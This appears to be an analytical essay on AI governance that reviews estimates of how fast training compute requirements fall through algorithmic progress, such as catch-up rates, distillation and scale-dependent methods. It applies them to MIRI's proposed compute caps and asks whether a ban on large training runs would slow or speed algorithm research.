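Since 2024, researchers have estimated that the training compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of 3, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within MIRI's 10^24 limit in a little over four years. If it falls by a factor of 10, that would take two years. These rates apply only to matching what someone has already built. Nobody has built AGI, so a developer working under a cap would also have to surpass the best existing models, and researchers know much less about how quickly better methods alone could achieve that.

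### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. Researchers can measure it fairly easily by noting which model first reached a given score, then looking for later models that reached it with less compute.

Frontier algorithmic progress is how much the best attainable capability rises when methods improve but compute stays fixed. To measure it directly, someone would have to train a model with old methods at modern scale and compare it with a new one. Developers have little reason to pay for that, so researchers usually extrapolate from small models or fit equations to existing ones.

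Developers who follow a leader already know that the capability is possible, and they can often train their own models on the leader's outputs. Catching up can therefore be much faster than advancing the frontier.

During a moratorium, the catch-up rate would determine how soon a run below the cap could reproduce the best models from before the ban. After that, capped models could improve only through frontier progress. If a country outside the agreement trained an AGI with a very large run, the catch-up rate would also determine how long the cap kept everyone else from doing the same.

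### The estimate of 3 times a year

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023, starting from the same kind of scaling law as Epoch's Direct Approach, in which a model's loss falls as its number of parameters N and training tokens D rise. They replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow every year even when the real ones stay the same:

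effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

In this equation, a 2020 model does as well as a 2015 model with more parameters and more training text. The constants a and b measure how fast methods improved. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the compute needed falls at the sum of the two rates. For example, if the parameters and the data needed for a given loss each halved every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every eight months.

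Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to about 230 models, using the models' results on three standard collections of text. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted results left out of the fit about as well as any. In that version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 6.1 months. The median halving time across the versions is 7.5 months, which is a threefold fall each year. The 95 per cent interval around that median runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, so the compute needed could be falling by a factor of as little as 1.4 a year or more than 100. The team is sceptical of the fastest rates.

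The researchers warn that their work is not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute, but no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction. The method also measures only how well a model predicts text, so it leaves out any gains from post-training.

Parker Whitfill, another researcher, later found a bug in the code, but it made little difference to the central figure. He also objected to the assumption that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts that the assumption could be a serious problem and that true progress might be up to nine times slower.

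Even so, a rate near 3-fold a year has some independent support. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the compute needed to classify images at a given accuracy halved about every nine months, a 2.5-fold drop each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2- to 6-fold a year.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Language models have improved so quickly that most tests become too easy within a few years, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and places models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on that benchmark. The original GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

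They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, using 12 models from three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability:

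e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold rate depends heavily on the Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The team found the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but had no strong reason to leave it out.

As a check, they also compared individual models directly, by finding the first model in a narrow band of capability and measuring how quickly later models reached that band with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Comparisons of this kind can easily go wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

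The same equation gives one of the few estimates of frontier progress. With training compute held fixed, better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the best models overall. On that estimate, a freeze on training compute would have slowed progress by a little under half, and the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would have taken almost two years. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The estimate also assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale, which the team had too little data to test.

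*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes a much smaller share of frontier progress to methods. It analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. It credits training compute with 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold at the frontier of the data, and that growth alone could account for the whole rise in the best score.

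Yet Mertens and colleagues also found that, among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years, or by a factor of roughly 7 a year. About half of the improvement came from methods that spread across the field, and the rest came from the companies' own techniques. They estimate that some companies got up to 61 times more out of their compute than small developers did. Under a cap, small developers could therefore gain a great deal by learning the best companies' existing techniques, even if nobody discovered new ones.

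Their study probably understates what better methods can do at the frontier. The best model in the final period it covers is GPT-4.5, which came before OpenAI applied large-scale reasoning training to its main models. OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, scored higher than GPT-4.5 on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Still, a moratorium would remove a large source of progress, since training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

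### Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, found much faster catch-up among recent models in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 60, in steps of five, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. He then fitted a straight line to their compute over time on a logarithmic scale, and its slope gave the yearly fall in compute for that score.

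| Score reached | First model | Last model | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | March 2023 | July 2025 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | July 2024 | July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | December 2024 | September 2025 | 5 | 17× |
| 40 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | August 2025 | September 2025 | 2 | 2× |
| 60 | August 2025 | September 2025 | 2 | 6× |

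The median slope across all twelve scores is 16 times a year, which means the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted more. That came to 57 times a year, which he rounds to 60. After considering other evidence, he expected the compute needed to fall by about 20 times over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

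He checked the result against two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did better on the tests. That is an 11-fold fall in compute, equivalent to about 47-fold a year. The two models also performed very similarly before post-training, so the saving did not come only from training the newer one to reason at length.

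In the comments on the post, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for poor methods with a lot of compute, so the critic expected any later model to look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought it significant that one or two models could move the average that much.

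The critic's other objection, that the slopes vary too widely to trust, is harder to answer. The line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. Scher agrees that nobody improved training methods tenfold in that week. Even without Grok 3, the line shows the compute needed falling more than 3,000-fold a year, which can't last. The line for 60, the highest score in the table, connects two models released 55 days apart. The second used about 1.3 times less compute, which works out to a sixfold fall over a full year. Scher gave the three highest scores no weight for this reason, although they still count towards his median.

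The estimated rate also depends on the score chosen as the threshold. The Epoch AI study of image classifiers found that this choice alone could change the estimate about tenfold. Early developers could reach an easy threshold just by using more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. Better methods seem to have contributed much more when the threshold is hard, because early methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

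Newer models may also score well because developers trained them for the tests. The index gives a lot of weight to tasks in which a model uses tools, and hardly anyone trained models for that in 2023. Test questions can also leak into training data. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in their own data by comparing benchmarks that AI companies publish results on with benchmarks they don't. Models did slightly better on the first group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Tuning for tests probably inflates Scher's rates somewhat but is unlikely to account for most of the fall.

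The cost of running the models is a more serious problem, because a developer can now save on training by spending more on inference. In Scher's Qwen comparison, the newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, at an estimated cost of $38 instead of $3.40. Scher replied that such sums rarely matter for dangerous uses, and cited an experiment in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic thought running costs matter for work at the edge of what models can usefully do. The critic's point seems stronger for AGI, since a system that costs far more than a human worker might have little economic effect.

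Prices give a separate measure of how quickly running costs are falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the factor is about 3, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Scher took price trends as slight evidence against his higher figures, although inference and training may not become more efficient at the same rate.

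By the end of the exchange, the critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up, and the two sides' forecasts were close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train any model that reached 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

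The date has passed, but the forecasts can't be tested with a current leaderboard. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to keep changing the benchmarks in its index, and a score of 65 on a newer version would not be equivalent. Testing the forecasts would require running the 2025 benchmarks on small models from 2026 and finding reliable figures for their training compute. Mistakes in such figures had pushed early versions of Scher's estimate as high as 200 times a year. Even with good data, the result might not show which forecast was better, because the critic's whole interval lies inside Scher's. A fall of only 3 times, to about 1.3 × 10^24, would count against the critic's forecast and still be within Scher's range. The critic also warned that the index would probably exaggerate true catch-up, so even a 13-fold fall would not establish that rate.

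### Where the savings come from

Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capability of Google's language model BERT with only 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so DistilBERT looks like a more than thirtyfold improvement in methods.

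Distillation can't raise the ceiling on capability in the same way. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model on more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can bring a smaller model close to the best existing one, but it won't let another 10^25 FLOP run surpass that model. During a moratorium, developers could keep using the strongest pre-ban models as teachers for models trained under the cap, but they would stop getting better teachers from large training runs.

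A moratorium on frontier training runs could slow catch-up sooner than past rates suggest, because it would freeze the larger "teacher" models from which small models are distilled. A commenter on Steve Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argued that distillation should produce one large gain and then nothing more. Byrnes replied that small models keep getting better because their teachers do. If both are right, freezing the teachers would eventually end the gains from distillation.

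Better training data is another cause. Developers filter web pages more carefully, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic data with existing models. Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, to show how much this can contribute. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a saving of roughly 600 times in seven years. Byrnes guesses that the factors might be:

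6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or slightly less than 2-fold a year. These figures are only guesses, but they show that the cost can fall a lot without anyone finding a much better way to learn.

Byrnes thinks that the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, and learning how to set it up properly were both large advances. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. Faster software has also helped, but those gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time. Some changes, such as training models to reason, let models do new things and are hard to measure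 as gains in efficiency.

He also doubts the higher rate that Dario Amodei suggested in 2025, a factor of about 4 a year. He suspects that part of it counts the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, which then spend more time waiting for one another, and rewrites its software to restore the old speed per chip. The company might call the rewrite a gain in efficiency, but an outsider would already have counted that gain as growth in compute.

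Byrnes says he is far from an expert, and he raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5 times to 10 times after an earlier round of comments. Some readers still thought it was too low. His main source had tested only a few innovations, mostly in very small models, and one commenter listed many newer ones from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The same commenter pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, used about a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families to do as well on a common-sense test. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. As this example shows, it can be hard to tell better algorithms from better data.

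Ho reaches a similar view of the causes in his 2026 review for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year would imply a millionfold improvement between them. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain an improvement that large. He suspects most of it comes from better data. Some of the rest may come from a few methods that give larger savings in larger runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found for the Transformer. He isn't fully satisfied with either explanation, partly because studies that tried to leave out distilled models still found very fast progress.

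Ho's best guess for the total, including post-training, is still about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. That is a reasonable central figure for catch-up, because it includes the post-training gains that older estimates mostly leave out and allows for the noise in Scher's slopes. It would be a poor guide to how fast capped models could advance towards AGI, since some of the gains depend on larger models that a ban would prevent. Developers could still improve their data under a ban on large training runs. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, so the rate would depend on how widely regulators applied that rule.

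### What models near the proposed caps can do

Some models trained with less compute than MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP are already quite capable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, an amount within MIRI's monitored band, but does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the newer model in Scher's check, would also have fallen below the cap.

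DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would have exceeded the cap by a factor of four, but it shows what developers could do with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP by late 2025. It scored 65.9 on the index, three times the original GPT-4's 21.5, although GPT-4 used more than twice as much training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, scored 50 when allowed to reason at length.

In Scher's full data, the first model to score above 65 was Grok 4, in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed 65 less than twelve weeks later with about 130 times less training compute. Progress during those twelve weeks can explain little of that difference. GPT-5 had already performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of its compute, so Grok 4 probably used much more than it needed. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp may also differ in ways that ten benchmarks don't measure. But the comparison shows that the largest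 training run is a poor guide to how much compute a given level of performance requires.

The compute needed for DeepSeek's score would have to fall by a factor of 3.8 to come within MIRI's cap. If it fell 10-fold a year, it would have reached the cap by about May 2026, and if it fell 3-fold a year, it would do so by about the end of 2026. So if a government adopted the 10^24 limit in 2027, developers could probably train models at least as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp legally, unless the restrictions on methods stopped them. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes more generally that regulators would have to keep lowering a compute threshold as training became more efficient. If progress continued for long enough, dangerous training could fit on clusters too small to monitor.

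Models in this range have also been improving quickly at a fixed amount of compute. Ho and colleagues compared models directly and found that the capability of those trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP rose by 0.3 to 0.8 units a year, about as fast as the frontier as a whole. If that continued under a ban, capped models would soon pass the best pre-ban models. However, while those gains were being made, developers could learn from much larger models by copying their methods and training on their outputs. No one has measured how quickly models of this size improve when the largest models stop getting bigger.

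## Would better algorithms still be found if large experiments were banned?

Researchers would probably keep finding better algorithms under a ban on large training runs, though more slowly. They developed many of the methods behind today's models in experiments far smaller than any proposed cap. But some of the most valuable methods save more compute as runs get larger, so a cap would make those methods harder to recognise and less useful. The size of the slowdown would depend on how low governments set the cap and how much total compute they left to researchers.

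### How much compute past discoveries took

The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett behind Epoch's Direct Approach) looked at 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they build on. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware's speed.

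The experiments behind many better algorithms used very little compute in total. Those in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed could repeat them all in a little over a day.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, or ways to divide it among many chips. The result is mathematically identical, so researchers don't have to train a model to check that it still learns as well. But they may need a lot of hardware for a short time; for example, they used the equivalent of about 480 H100s for one method of splitting a model across a cluster.

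Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. He considered limiting total computation to the amount used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or limiting hardware to eight H100s. Either limit would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

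The caps in actual proposals are much looser. The innovation on Barnett's list that used the most compute, training a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP per run would therefore not have stopped any of the published experiments, and neither would Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. Two-thirds of the innovations each took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, so under MIRI's draft their developers would not have needed approval for the size of their runs.

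However, the experiments are getting bigger. Excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP, Barnett found that the computation used to develop a new method grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware by about 2.1. The computation that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips alone can't explain this growth. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress.

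His main result is that half of the innovations would have been possible under the stricter cap, but all of those predate 2024. The eight from 2024 each took more computation than training GPT-2. Newer methods may be harder to find, or researchers may have used more computation simply because they had more chips.

### What the published figures leave out

Papers mostly describe the experiments that worked. A team may have tried dozens of ideas before the one it published, and Barnett's totals don't include those attempts. He calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used.

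They also leave out much of the work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. Only some of the original papers include such a test, and later teams may use far more compute on it than the inventors did. One team used about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to develop a way of training models to fill gaps in the middle of a text. DeepSeek then used another 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test the method before adopting it.

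Other gaps in the data probably make caps look less restrictive than they would be. Barnett could not find the hardware used for 13 of the innovations, ten of which took more than 10^22 FLOP. He had no information on companies' secret methods, and he left out post-training. He also counts every innovation equally, although some contributed far more than others, so a cap that blocked half of them might have prevented much more or much less than half of the progress.

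On the other hand, researchers could have managed with less compute. The leading laboratories had plenty of it during the period Barnett studied and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and run the same chips for longer. They might also pursue different methods, such as ones that take little compute to test and work well in small models.

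Chinese companies already work with limited compute to some extent. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. DeepSeek nevertheless came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. However, DeepSeek was following companies that had already shown what was possible, and nobody trying to advance the frontier under a worldwide cap would have that advantage.

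### Methods that save more in larger runs

A cap on experiment size could slow algorithmic progress more if the best methods only work well at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT give evidence that they do. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold saving in compute that Ho and colleagues estimated for roughly the decade to 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to measure its contribution. Using a small Transformer, they measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements individually cut compute by less than a factor of two. The combined improvements made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would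 have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, including better data. The total improvement was about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 in the figure from Ho and colleagues unexplained.

They think the missing part comes from methods whose savings grow with scale. To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

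loss − 1.9 = A × (training FLOP)^−α

The constant 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer gets more out of every increase in compute. If C is the compute an LSTM needs to reach some loss, the Transformer's saving at that loss grows in proportion to

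C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each time C rises tenfold, the saving nearly doubles. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss the Transformer could reach with about 10^15 FLOP. At a lower loss, which took the LSTM about a hundred times more compute to reach than the first, the Transformer was 29 times as efficient. If the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Researchers who saw only the smallest runs would have greatly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at larger scales.

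A second change also saved more compute at larger scales. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Correcting this reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 scale. Together, the two changes reduced it by a factor of about 1,300, out of a total factor of 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. That is 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally.

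These totals are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than such a model needs. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be from 485 to almost 36,000. Someone might also find better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more certain than the figure of 352.

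The effect of a ban on large experiments depends on what counts as large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years. A cap at that level would have removed most of the benefit of better methods. But MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is almost 80 times larger than the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 352-fold saving. Developers under MIRI's cap would keep nearly all the gains that the Transformer has delivered so far, but they would lose any further gains from larger runs and the benefit of any new method that works only above the cap.

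A cap on the size of training runs would also remove some of what researchers have been measuring as algorithmic progress. If developers used the same kind of Transformer every year and only made their runs larger, its efficiency would seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an older Transformer. Any part of the historical rate that comes from this effect would end once runs stopped growing.

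*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, researchers could discover excellent methods during a moratorium and gain almost nothing from them until it ended. Capabilities might then rise very quickly, because developers would have years of unused ideas. Real algorithms depend less on large amounts of compute, since even the Transformer helped in tiny models.

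Work on training data may depend less on large runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that compared datasets in runs of between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. The researchers claimed that their best dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of ten, though most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. If better data is behind much of recent progress, as Epoch AI suspects, researchers could continue much of that work without exceeding even MIRI's lower threshold.

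### Tests in small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two groups. Compute-independent methods help at every scale, while compute-dependent methods help large models much more than small ones, which they barely improve or even make worse. The team tested several methods in two small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain of 2 means that a method let the model reach the same loss with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means that the model needed more.

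| Change to the model | Expected type | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two together with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A useful method can look useless at first. The benefit of multi-query attention wasn't obvious because the first tests used mainly small models, as Josephson (2025) points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* A Transformer relates each new token to earlier ones through several "attention heads", each of which keeps its own record of the earlier tokens. With multi-query attention, the heads share one record, which saves memory. When the method was introduced in 2019, it made almost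 no difference to training time, but it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 in the part of the model that writes the output. Small models gain little from sharing a record because their records are already small. In large models working on long texts, memory for these records becomes a serious limit, and many developers adopted the method.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress could continue even if compute were frozen, because some methods help at any scale. Their results support this only weakly. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to show whether it would keep falling. The compute-dependent methods improved with size but did not clearly beat the baseline. The figure for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong, because its loss was much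 lower than the baseline's, which should count as a gain above 1 under the team's definition.

The stronger evidence for compute-dependence is historical. Sanderson and colleagues use published results to estimate gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models. They estimate gains of about 1.7 times each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. Josephson, who worked on the experiments, guesses that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain.

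But researchers did not need very large training runs to see the Transformer's advantage. On English-to-German translation, the basic version used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and outperformed the best earlier system, which used 7.7 × 10^19. Each used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute allowed under MIRI's cap.

Tom Davidson, whose model of AI takeoff came up earlier, objects that researchers can often use small experiments to predict how a method will perform in large ones. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can now afford a frontier run. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains without a full-sized run.

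Even if Josephson is right, most proposed moratoriums would allow such experiments. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40 per cent of top speed perform about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about one-fortieth of MIRI's cap, although developers would need approval for a run of that size. MIRI's rule that developers use only approved methods would restrict this research much more than a compute cap alone.

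### How much compute goes to experiments

Laboratories already use more compute for research than for the training runs that produce their released models. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, with a similar pattern at other laboratories. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

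Public accounts of spending can obscure how much compute goes to experiments. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the last sum spread over several years. The training category includes much more than final runs, such as "derisking runs", in which developers try out a training plan before committing to the full-sized version.

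Spending somewhat overstates the computation used in experiments, because chips sit idle between small runs, when jobs fail and while researchers look for bugs. Engineers keep chips busy during a final run, so a dollar buys more useful operations there. A ban would also stop the largest derisking runs, and nobody has published how much of the experimental budget goes to them.

Still, these figures suggest that a ban on frontier runs would leave a company with most of its research compute. At 40 per cent of top speed, a thousand H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete more than a thousand runs of that size a year. If the law limited only the size of each run, researchers could test many ideas at the full permitted scale.

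Testing at the permitted scale would also remove part of the validation problem. Laboratories now need large tests to learn whether a method will work in an even larger model. Someone trying to build AGI with 10^24 FLOP would only need to know that the method works at 10^24. They could miss a method that helps at 10^26 but not at 10^24 without harming their attempt, though the omission would matter to a secret project or to developers waiting for the ban to end.

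OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that, besides having good ideas, its researchers have to test improvements at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and combine the successful ideas in a main run. It said that a failure at any stage can hold up the rest, and that it expects compute to become a more important limit as AI speeds up other parts of the work. A cap would interrupt the main run, but researchers could continue the earlier stages on a large stock of chips.

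### Could a ban speed up the search for AGI?

Some opponents of a pause argue that banning large runs would bring AGI closer. Many researchers at frontier laboratories now work on enlarging and adjusting a known design. That work is expensive but fairly reliable, so they have little reason to risk their careers on something unfamiliar. If large runs became illegal, many of them might turn to neglected ideas from neuroscience or older computer science, which take a lot of thought but little compute to test. If AGI depends on such an idea, the ban could help someone find it.

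The spending figures suggest that a ban would release less compute for experiments than part of this argument assumes. If experiments already take more than half of a company's research compute, giving them all of it would less than double their compute. The company could also take chips away from its customers, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the research.

The claim about talent is harder to test. Companies already have good reason to look for better algorithms, because a more efficient method makes every large run more valuable. A ban would remove that incentive, but it would also make better algorithms the main way to get ahead of a rival. Researchers might then take more risks, but investors might also fund fewer researchers.

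A more basic objection is that finding new ideas takes a great deal of trial and error. A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 forum post, argues that the neat explanations in research papers obscure this. The commenter says that when compute is short, researchers fiddle with small details that have no lasting value, or publish good ideas with tests too small to convince anyone. The commenter asks readers to imagine that computers had stopped improving in 2011, when a leading graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory. It is hard to believe that researchers would eventually have developed GPT-4 anyway. Another commenter says that DeepMind tried about 17 configurations of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, before one worked, and might have tried fewer if each had cost twice as much.

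A third commenter replied that algorithm research mainly needs many fairly small runs, which most proposed restrictions on chips would not block. This seems right for a cap on the size of each run, which leaves existing chips in use and can make more of them available for small runs. The hardware freeze in the 2011 example makes every experiment harder, and a heavy tax on chips could have a similar effect.

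A ban on large runs probably wouldn't speed up research on current methods, because it would prevent large tests and free only a modest amount of compute. It could speed up the search for an entirely different approach if enough researchers changed direction. No good historical example shows how many would, and an unfamiliar idea may still need years of work by people who understand it well.

### The case for restricting research

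Barnett concludes that compute caps probably need support from other measures, including laws. He also helped write the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues, who argue for restricting research because algorithms could undermine a cap in three ways.

If algorithms improve steadily and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors monitor must shrink at the same rate to keep the same level of control. At that rate, one H100 could match the 16 chips in MIRI's limit after about two and a half years. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

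Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A similar jump during a moratorium would let two or three chips do the work of sixteen. Inspectors have time to lower the limits when progress is steady, but they might get almost no warning of a jump. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about methods that would get much more out of inference or fine-tuning, because an agreement aimed at large training runs does less to control either.

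The last danger is a different paradigm that needs far less computation than deep learning. A compute cap would be little use against it.

Scale-dependence is a reason to limit both algorithms and compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats it as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms alone would not work. Even if algorithms research stopped completely, developers could get larger efficiency gains from known methods by using them in larger runs.

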